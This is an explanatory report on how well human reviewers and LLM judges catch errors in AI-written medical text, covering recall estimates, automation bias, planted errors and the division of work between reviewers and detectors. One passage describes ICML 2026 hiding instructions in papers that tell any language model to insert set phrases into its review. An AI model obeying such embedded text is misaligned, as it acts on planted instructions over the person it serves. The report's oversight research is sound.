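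The formula assumes that the readers miss errors independently, and the estimate is too low if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the outputs contain 200 errors, of which 125 are invented facts and 75 are omissions. Neither reader looks for omissions, and each finds 40% of the invented facts. They therefore find 50 errors each, with 20 of them in common, as before. The formula still gives 125, which leaves out all 75 omissions.

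Shared misses are likely even without such an obvious gap, because some errors are harder than others for every reader. The estimate can also be too high if the readers specialise. A pharmacist who mainly checks doses and a nurse who mainly checks for missing information will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss very little. Planting some omissions in the same outputs would help show whether both readers overlook that kind of error.

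### How much a single reader missed in medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how many factual errors people miss in AI-written medical answers. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of these, they had told GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error. The 20 reviewers were AI researchers, medical professionals or students training for medical careers. They read the answers one section (usually a paragraph or list item) at a time. GPT-5 also checked the sections as an LLM judge.

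The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim and had at least two human readers. Pairs of readers gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance because they marked only about 10% of sections as faulty. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.15. When one reader marked an error in a section, another reader of that section also marked one only about 23% of the time. All of a section's readers agreed that it contained an error in just six cases.

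Low agreement could mean that the readers missed real errors or that they flagged sound text. To find out which, Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections for adjudication:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| The human readers disagreed | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge flagged an error | 389 |
| GPT-4.1 should have inserted an error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
| The human readers flagged an error, but the LLM judge did not | 8 |

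At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker judged each section. The general practitioners gave a first verdict from their own knowledge and could change it after reading the earlier comments. They found an error in 65% of cases at first and in another 20% after reading the comments. The fact-checkers also searched for evidence and found an error in about 75%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from reviewers who had missed something.

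The results below compare the first readers and several LLM judges with the adjudicated labels:

| | Recall, by general practitioners' verdicts | Recall, by fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader | 21% | 20% | 87% and 75% |
| Original GPT-5 judge | 71% | 80% | 90% and 90% |
| New runs of GPT-5 | 67% | 74% | 82% and 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% | 83% and 81% |

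The original judge had an advantage because it helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw. The adjudicators could confirm an error that only the judge had found, but a section with an error that only another program would have found probably never reached them and was counted as sound. The new runs of GPT-5 and the runs of Gemini did not help choose the sections. Their recall was lower, but they still found roughly three times as many errors as a single person did. GPT-5 may have kept part of the advantage, since new runs of the same model tend to flag similar things.

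All these recall figures are probably too high, because adjudicators never saw about 900 sections that both the people and the judge had passed. If the human readers together count as one reader and the judge as the other, the two-reader formula applied to the published counts gives a rough estimate of 220 to 480 faulty sections among those 900. Cecil and Freedman do not report this estimate. It would be too low if people and the judge tend to miss the same errors, and too high if the adjudicators accepted flags too readily.

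The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the human readers, because they were told they did not need to verify references, yet an adjudicator could count a wrong citation as a minor error. The adjudicators were not a perfect standard either. When two general practitioners judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they labelled nearly everything an error. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Still, the missed errors were not all trivial. In 35% of their first verdicts, given before they read any comments, the general practitioners reported false information that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

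One person found far fewer errors than the judge, but a group of people found many that the judge missed. The judge passed 207 sections that at least one human reader had flagged, and the counts imply that the general practitioners upheld the flags on at least two-thirds of these. They also upheld the judge's flags on at least 84% of the 389 sections that only the judge had flagged.

Looking things up may explain why the medical professionals did worse than the other readers. Measured against the general practitioners' verdicts, the professionals' recall was 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. But the groups read different answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training or of looking things up.

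Readers also rated the overall accuracy of each answer, and even more errors went unnoticed in these ratings. Most of the longer answers with the top rating contained at least one faulty section. A reviewer who approves a long answer from a general impression may overlook errors that would be clear in a closer reading.

The same problem affected a collection of medical answers that other researchers had labelled. The judge flagged 65 sections where the labels recorded no error, and general practitioners upheld 78% of those flags. One of the errors concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. These figures do not measure the original labellers' recall, because the practitioners reviewed only sections where the judge disagreed with the labels. Some of the other errors were also of kinds the labellers had not been looking for.

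### How many errors physicians corrected in drafted replies

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested reviewers who had to approve a text rather than label its errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient.

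Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, a recall of about 33%. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts.

The errors varied in seriousness. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelt drug name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft mistook a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five physicians caught that error.

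Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of careful review would count those replies as properly checked.

The experiment covers 80 decisions but only four errors, and four other errors could have given a very different result. It also measured what physicians sent, not what they noticed. Some may have seen the misspelt drug name and thought it too minor to fix, though that explanation is hard to believe for the child's symptoms. 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, which may have made them less careful. But the experiment had no comparison group that replied unaided, so it cannot show whether the AI drafts caused the misses.

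### Why published recall figures are hard to compare

Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers themselves, but they collected published figures that run from about 25% to 92%. Besides the experiment by Biro and colleagues, the figures come from *MEDEC*, from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, and from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. The original publications show that these figures measure different things:

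| Source | Reviewers and task | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians edited AI-drafted replies | 33% | Faulty drafts that they corrected |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors looked for a planted error in clinical notes | 80% and 72% | Notes that they correctly labelled as faulty or sound |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians marked what AI summaries had left out | 50% | Omissions on GPT-5's list that they also marked |
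| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists proofread emergency reports | 42% to 92% | Planted omissions that they found |

*MEDEC* reports the doctors' accuracy, which counts the correct notes they passed as well as the errors they caught. About 51% of the notes in the full test set contained an error, so a doctor who passed every note would have been right about 49% of the time. If the notes that the doctors read had the same mix, a doctor with 80% accuracy could have flagged anywhere from about 60% to 100% of the notes with errors. Accuracy was lower, at 66% and 67%, when the doctors also had to identify the faulty sentence. All the planted errors were wrong statements, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, so the results don't measure how well doctors detect omissions.

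Bedi and colleagues studied omissions with clinicians who had the source text beside the summary, knew to look for missing information, and spent about 11 minutes on each review. Their recall was 50.4%, measured against a list of omissions made by GPT-5. A busy doctor might find fewer, but the figure may understate what reviewers notice, because a listed fact counted as missed even if the clinician had decided it was not worth including. Even a very careful reader would probably not have matched GPT-5's whole list. When two clinicians labelled omissions for a separate check, their agreement was 0.72 for consultation notes and 0.85 for hospital summaries, where 1 is a perfect match.

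The radiologists had easier omissions to find. A report might describe a blocked sinus in its findings and then conclude that the scan was normal, or lose the "no" from "no fracture". A reader can often notice such a contradiction without seeing the scan. There were also only 12 omissions, so finding one more raised a radiologist's recall for omissions by 8 percentage points. Across all 64 planted errors, recall was 36% to 53% for trainees and 72% to 94% for senior radiologists, which suggests that experience helped a great deal.

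A hospital cannot use these figures to determine how many errors its own reviewers miss. It would need to test them on the kind of document they usually review, with the same evidence and about as much time as they have in ordinary work. The test should also contain a realistic share of faulty documents. Half of the radiology reports contained an error, and Shen and colleagues warn that their detection rates do not represent routine practice.

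### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the images did.

The searchers' expectations seem to explain much of the difference. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred images tends to stop searching the next one sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, because they have learned that a doubtful shape is probably nothing.

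Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 experiment, Karla Evans and colleagues added test mammograms to a hospital's routine screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the test cases, compared with about 12% when half of the cases they read showed cancer.

Airport baggage screeners face an extreme version of this problem, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use software that adds an artificial image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport can measure each screener's recall, and the screener finds out about misses that would otherwise go unnoticed. The added images also make threats appear more often than they would in real bags.

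Laboratory experiments suggest that this approach can help. Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses in a long search for rare targets by interrupting it with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. People may raise more false alarms as they become more willing to report targets, so an organisation should measure those too.

A hospital could plant errors in AI-written notes in the same way, but this would cost more because a convincing omission needs careful editing and checking, whereas software can add a knife to the scan of almost any bag. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily notes contain a real error. Adding 90 notes with planted errors would raise the share of faulty notes from 0.1% to about 1%. At $4 per check, reading the extra notes would cost $360 a day, plus the cost of writing them. Errors would still be rare. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted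 errors without getting better at finding real ones.

### Whether better models will leave errors that are harder to find

As models improve, errors become rarer, so the low-prevalence effect gives some reason to expect that reviewers will miss a larger share of them. This is an inference from research on images. Checking a note against a transcript is a different task, and none of the experiments with AI-written text described here varied how common errors were. Biro and colleagues suggested that the many correct drafts may have made physicians less vigilant, according to Medical Economics, but they did not test this. Four of the 18 drafts in their experiment (22%) were faulty, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain why physicians missed so many errors.

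The remaining errors may also become subtler. Developers can easily notice and fix a note that names the wrong patient, but they may overlook one that leaves out a relevant symptom. A stronger model may write false statements that fit better with the rest of the note. Both effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they cause people to miss more of a better model's errors. Better models could also make errors easier to find, for example by linking each statement to the part of the transcript that supports it.

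Two experiments could separate the effect of rarity from that of subtlety. To test rarity, researchers could put the same faulty notes into two queues, one where half of the notes are faulty and one where 2% are. To test subtlety, they could use errors from an older and a newer model and keep the share of faulty notes equal. The list of errors would need to come from a thorough search by many people and several kinds of program, because one ordinary round of review would miss the errors that are hardest to find.

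A more accurate model can be safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older model makes an error in 10% of 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so they catch 700 and miss 300. If a newer model makes an error in only 1% of 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they catch 40 and miss 60.

An organisation that still assumes a recall of 70% would estimate from the 40 reported errors that there were about 57 in total and that only 17 got through, when 60 actually did. Comparing two readers' findings also becomes less reliable as errors become rarer. If the outputs contain 10 errors and each reader independently finds 40% of them, they will both find fewer than two of the same errors on average. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation decides how many to use, but it has to keep updating them to resemble the current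 model's mistakes.

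## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the AI

A reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion first may miss an error they would have found on their own. This is called automation bias, and it weakens the main argument for human review, because a reviewer who adopts the AI's conclusion also accepts any errors in it.

### How reviewers come to repeat the model's errors

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If an AI rates a patient's risk as low, a doctor who would otherwise have rated it high may settle on medium. Reviewers may also look mainly for evidence that supports the AI's answer (confirmation bias).

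Agreeing is also usually less work, because approving an output takes a click, while rejecting it often means writing a correction. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by having 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, and the other half also had to correct them.

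Workers who had to supply a correction let through more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong. Requiring a correction is therefore a bad choice wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

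A reviewer's trust in an AI can grow over a run of correct outputs. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified 60 images of invented tissue samples, each shown with an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong about all ten samples of one type and right about the other 50. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy made more mistakes on those ten samples as the task went on. After the suggestions stopped, they misclassified 19% of samples of that type, compared with 3% of equally difficult samples that the AI had classified correctly. A reviewer may therefore repeat a model's error even when working without it.

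Beck and colleagues found no such effect from early experience. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but both groups treated the next seven about the same. Three examples may be too few to change what people already believe about AI. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptics did. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. A bonus of £0.75 for the top tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was too small.

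Time pressure probably makes all this worse. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's answer when they had less time to decide. Fluent, confident prose may also make a wrong output more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, found no study that tested this directly.

Reviewers can approve wrong outputs because they lack the knowledge to spot the error, as well as because they trust the AI too much. The workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count, and many of them probably did not understand those rules. Every worker saw the AI's figures, so the experiment did not measure how many errors they would have made alone.

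### What happens when clinicians receive wrong advice

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. According to Sánchez, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

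Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each came with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* also compares clinicians' accuracy when an AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong:

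| Reviewers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mammogram readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced mammogram readers | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage trainees choosing the next step (Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees choosing the next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |
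| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Experience helped in both breast-imaging experiments, but it protected Atman and colleagues' advanced trainees far better than Dratsch's experts. The trainees' task may have been easier, because they read descriptions of the findings instead of images and the wrong risk estimates were typically off by about 41 percentage points. An AI that is wrong half the time also gives people good reason to distrust it.

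These gaps probably overstate the harm, because correct advice may have raised the clinicians' scores in the middle column above what they would have scored alone. Comparisons with unaided work are more informative. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also describes, the readers typically found 71% of a set of cancers unaided. When they used an AI that had missed those cancers, they found only 39%. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag as reassurance. If reviewers of AI-written notes react the same way, they will read notes less carefully when a detector has passed them.

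A larger experiment found a smaller effect. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) reports that a systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points.

Training does not necessarily prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for some of the physicians, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though consulting the advice was optional. The trial did not test whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

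Clinicians in real clinics also miss wrong AI advice. Sebin and Sebin describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics that found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. In 67 of those visits, the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so a bad recommendation in a note does not always harm the patient.

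### How research can strengthen a wrong belief

Giving reviewers time to investigate may not restore their independence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

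After doing research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken this as support for its conclusion. Overall, they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they did notice some problems.

The participants finally answered 73% to 74% of questions correctly, slightly below the AI's score. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Seeing those answers seems to have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's, although ten people are too few to be sure.

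This matters for human review despite the equal averages. A reviewer who scores 74% mainly by agreeing with the AI adds little to it, whereas one who scores 73% alone will get some questions right that the AI gets wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

A reviewer who makes a judgement before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in which 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants rated each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other half did so afterwards.

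In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them gave the right answer this time, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group.

In this experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating. The published counts imply that 67 chose "medium", so most of those who went wrong had compromised between the testimony and the AI. These results do not support the description in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on testing AI models, which cites the experiment as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a wrong machine.

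A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. People judged better before they saw the wrong ratings, but lost that advantage afterwards. Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which judging first did lead to better decisions, so the effect may depend on the task.

An organisation that asks for an early judgement should therefore keep a record of it that the reviewer cannot overwrite. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and sending disagreements to another person. However, reviewers who judge first may lose the benefit of good advice. In the two cases where the AI was right, people who saw its rating first did better in the smaller experiment, though not in the larger one.

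### Hiding automated scores and flags

A reviewer has to see the AI-written note, but does not have to see an automated detector's assessment of it. The detector's score is easy to hide, but reviewers who receive only flagged notes still know that the detector flagged a possible error in each one. The independent clinician who upheld all 16 suspected errors for Fox and colleagues was in this position. Mixing in some unlabelled notes that the detector had not flagged would make a reviewer's agreement more informative.

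To check for omissions, reviewers could also read the transcript before they open the note and list the facts the note should contain. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* similarly recommends that experts decide what information matters and a language model check which answers contain it. This saves people from reading many similar answers and keeps the model from choosing the standard, but the model can still misjudge whether an answer contains the information.

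Another problem, according to the essay, is that reviewers who grade long answers without any support find the work tedious and apply complex criteria inconsistently. Their judgements may therefore be inaccurate even though hiding the AI's verdict makes them independent.

### Sources, workload and second readers

Some organisations could require reviewers to cite the passage that supports each statement they approve. This would make it harder to approve a note without opening the transcript. The experiment with emissions figures suggests that approving and rejecting should take similar effort, because requiring evidence only for rejections encourages people to approve.

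The evidence for citing sources is indirect. Looking things up may have helped some readers in Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, but Recchia's freelancers also looked for sources, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. A reviewer should probably have to search for evidence against a statement as well as for it, though neither search would catch omissions.

Limits on workload have better support. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind. Overload can also make people dismiss good warnings. Sebin and Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more. If a careful check takes four minutes, a reviewer can do 90 in six hours. If a manager assigns 200, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each. But extra time helps only if people use it, and few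 of the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study researched for longer than 20 minutes when explicitly allowed to.

A second reader provides an independent check only if they see neither the AI's verdict nor the first reader's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

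Two readers who have both seen the AI's verdict may agree closely because it influenced them both. Suppose 100 notes each contain an error, and a detector flags 50 of them and passes the other 50. Two readers who see these verdicts each find 90% of the errors in the flagged notes but only 10% of those in the passed notes. Each reader therefore finds 50 errors, and about 41 of these are the same. The formula for comparing two readers gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 errors. Since the readers found 59 different errors between them, they appear to have missed about two, when they actually missed 41.

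### Explanations and warnings

There is only weak evidence that explanations help people judge whether an AI's answer is sound, though developers often add them for this purpose. Explanations that marked parts of the image did not significantly protect the 457 clinicians from the biased AI. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

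Explanations can increase trust in a wrong answer, and a persuasive one may make the answer harder to reject. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that a program produces after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it.

An explanation of an AI's output is more useful if it makes the output easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Linking each sentence of an AI-written note to the relevant part of the transcript could make checking faster without giving the reviewer an argument that the sentence is correct.

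Showing reviewers arguments for both sides may also help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed four hard questions with a language model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This half was not significantly more accurate overall, but was more accurate when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare the groups on wrong answers, so that result needs to be replicated.

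Warnings reduce automation bias but do not remove it. When Vicente and Matute told students that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the students misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong. Students who were told that 80% of the suggestions were correct misclassified 20% of these samples, and students who were told nothing about accuracy misclassified 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked alone.

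The students who heard nothing about the AI's accuracy later gave the best estimate of its error rate, yet they had followed its wrong suggestions most often. A reviewer can know how often an AI errs without knowing which outputs are wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar behaviour among clinicians reading chest X-rays, who followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

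### Reviewers who use AI to do the review

Reviewers can also lose their independence by asking an AI model to do the review. The organisation then pays for human review but gets an LLM judge, which may have the same weaknesses as the original model.

Paid online workers often use AI when a task involves writing. Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise text. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants recruited through the website Prolific said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. Neither figure applies directly to people who label errors, since using AI to choose a label saves less effort than using it to write a paragraph.

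Some scientific peer reviewers also have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, analysed about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and reported in November 2025 that 21% were fully AI-generated. In a survey of about 1,600 researchers that the publisher Frontiers released in December 2025, just over half said they had used AI in peer review. That figure includes people who only wanted help with their wording and may still have formed their own opinion of the paper.

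Detectors cannot reliably tell whether an individual review was written with AI. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested 18 detection methods on peer reviews and found that most could not catch many AI-written reviews without also flagging many human-written ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reviewers use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 160 reviewers correctly and 40 wrongly, so one in five of the flagged reviewers did not use AI.

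Hidden instructions give stronger evidence that a reviewer used AI. The organisers of another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, hid text in the papers telling any language model to include particular phrases in its review. They found those phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. This method produces few false accusations, but it misses anyone who notices the phrases or rewrites the review.

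None of these methods works when a reviewer's label is just a click. Questions designed to catch inattentive workers don't help much either, because an AI agent that Sean Westwood tested in 2025 passed 99.8% of them. An organisation can have reviewers work on computers without access to outside AI models, or record their screens, as Recchia and colleagues did. It can also plant errors that popular models usually miss and people usually find. A reviewer who misses mainly those errors may be relying on a model.

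### Signs that a review has become a formality

The clearest sign that a reviewer isn't judging independently is an approval that took less time than reading the output would. A 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, before the reviewer checks anything against the transcript. If most approvals take 20 seconds, reviewers aren't reading most of the notes in full. Doctors at one insurer reportedly denied claims in less than 20 seconds.

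The length of a review is an unreliable sign of care, because a slow reviewer may be confused or away from the desk rather than thorough. In the emissions experiment, the total time workers spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although those who took longer did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

A rejection rate close to zero is suspicious if other evidence shows that errors are common. Reviewers cannot have caught more faulty outputs than they rejected or corrected, so:

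highest possible recall = share rejected or corrected ÷ prevalence

If a careful audit finds errors in 5% of notes and reviewers reject or correct only 0.1% of notes, they are catching at most 2% of the faulty ones. The same 0.1% would be reassuring if only 0.1% of notes contained an error and those were the notes being rejected or corrected. Counting every edit as a correction makes the upper limit too high, because people can edit a draft and leave the error in, as some physicians did with AI-drafted replies.

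Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The officials may have deferred to it too readily, but the 18% figure covers only the high-risk group, and agreeing with the lower ratings may have been reasonable.

Measuring how often reviewers accept wrong outputs is therefore more useful than measuring how often they agree with the AI overall. Sebin and Sebin include the first measure among the indicators they recommend for hospitals. Sánchez also proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with an AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated this as a measure of safety.

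Planted errors provide the most direct evidence. By the rule of three, a reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors probably catches less than about 15% of such errors. To find out whether the AI's verdict is the cause, an organisation can give the same faulty notes to two groups of reviewers and show only one group an automated verdict that the notes are sound. If the group without the verdict finds many more of the errors, the other group is relying on the verdict instead of its own judgement. If both groups miss most of the errors, hiding the verdict will not fix the problem.

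## Dividing the work between people and automated detectors

An organisation that uses both human reviewers and an automated detector has to decide which outputs each checks and which verdict counts when they disagree. These decisions can have as much effect as the reviewers' skill on how many errors get through.

### Ways to combine a reviewer with a detector

Often a person reads only the outputs that the detector flags. Alternatively, a person and a detector can each check every output without seeing the other's verdict, and a second person settles any disagreements. This takes slightly more human work than full review.

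People can also review everything first and then have a detector look for errors they missed. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, did this with AI research papers that had already passed peer review. GPT-5 flagged possible mistakes in formulas, calculations, tables and text, and a second GPT-5 step removed those it classified as unfounded. The researchers checked the 316 that remained in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), most of them minor. This percentage might be lower elsewhere, because they had picked papers in which the program flagged at least one possible serious mistake. The program found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in other papers.

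Suppose an LLM judge screens 10,000 outputs, 200 of which contain an error, and people review only the outputs it flags. With a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge flags 150 of the faulty outputs and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, or 640 in total. Reviewers with a recall of 60% catch 90 of the 150 flagged errors and dismiss the other 60. They never see the 50 errors that the judge missed.

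If reviewers with the same recall read all 10,000 outputs, they catch 120 errors, which is 30 more, but they do about 16 times as many reviews. At $4 per review, the cost rises from $2,560 to $40,000, an increase of about $1,250 for each extra error caught.

The table compares these arrangements with some others. It assumes that people never flag a sound output, that people and the judge miss errors independently, and that anyone who takes a second look also has a recall of 60%.

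| Arrangement | Human reviews | Errors caught (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags, person decides | 640 | 90 |
| Person reviews everything | 10,000 | 120 |
| Person reviews everything, judge looks for misses, second person checks its flags | 10,550 | 156 |
| Person and judge both review everything, second person settles disagreements | 10,580 | 144 |
| Judge decides alone | 0 | 150, but it also rejects 490 sound outputs |

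Having the second person settle every disagreement catches fewer errors than having them look only for misses. In settling disagreements, they also review 30 errors that only the first person found, and wrongly dismiss 12 of them. Settling every disagreement would compare better if the first person raised many false alarms.

The judge catches more errors alone than with a person checking its flags, because a reviewer who sees only flagged outputs can dismiss a correct flag but cannot find an error the judge missed. The reviewer does release 490 sound outputs that the judge flagged. That may not justify 60 extra errors if a program can easily replace each rejected output. Releasing sound outputs matters much more if a rejection delays a letter that a patient needs.

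People and judges probably do not miss errors independently. If the errors that the judge flags are also the easiest for people to see, reviewers might catch 105 of the 150 flagged errors and 15 of the 50 that the judge misses. Full review would still catch 120 errors, 15 more than reviewing only the flagged outputs. If people are instead better at noticing the errors that the judge misses, full review has a bigger advantage. Errors are also more common among the flagged outputs (23%) than in the whole queue (2%), which may help reviewers stay alert.

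### Sampling the outputs that nobody flagged

The 90 confirmed errors do not show how many errors the judge missed, and a fall in confirmed errors can also mislead. Suppose the AI model improves and makes 133 errors instead of 200. The judge then flags about 593 outputs, and reviewers confirm 60 errors. Now suppose the model still makes 200 errors, but of a new kind, and the judge's recall falls to 50%. It flags 590 outputs, and reviewers again confirm 60 errors. A manager who sees only the confirmed errors would probably conclude in both cases that the model had improved, although the judge misses 33 errors in the first case and 100 in the second.

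Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs too. In the original queue, 50 of the 9,360 unflagged outputs contain an error. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they read would report about one error per 312 outputs, so they need to read about 940 outputs to have a 95% chance of reporting at least one. Reading that many costs about $3,700, but the organisation can spread the cost by having them read 100 a day.

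### Letting the detector decide when it is confident

An LLM judge could settle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to choose the confidence threshold and tested it on judges that predicted which of two AI responses people would prefer.

Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues measured it indirectly. They ran the judge up to five times on the same case, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. Confidence is high when the judge favours the same response whichever person it imitates. On one dataset, this method more than halved the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often people agreed with it.

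They then set the threshold using about 500 human-labelled cases. Starting with the strictest threshold, they lowered it step by step, each time calculating how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagreed with people, plus a margin for sampling error. They stopped before this figure exceeded the permitted level. If a user asks for 85% agreement, there is at least a 90% chance that the threshold will achieve it on new cases of the same kind.

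If a cheap automated judge's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger one. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and an organisation could send the case to a person.

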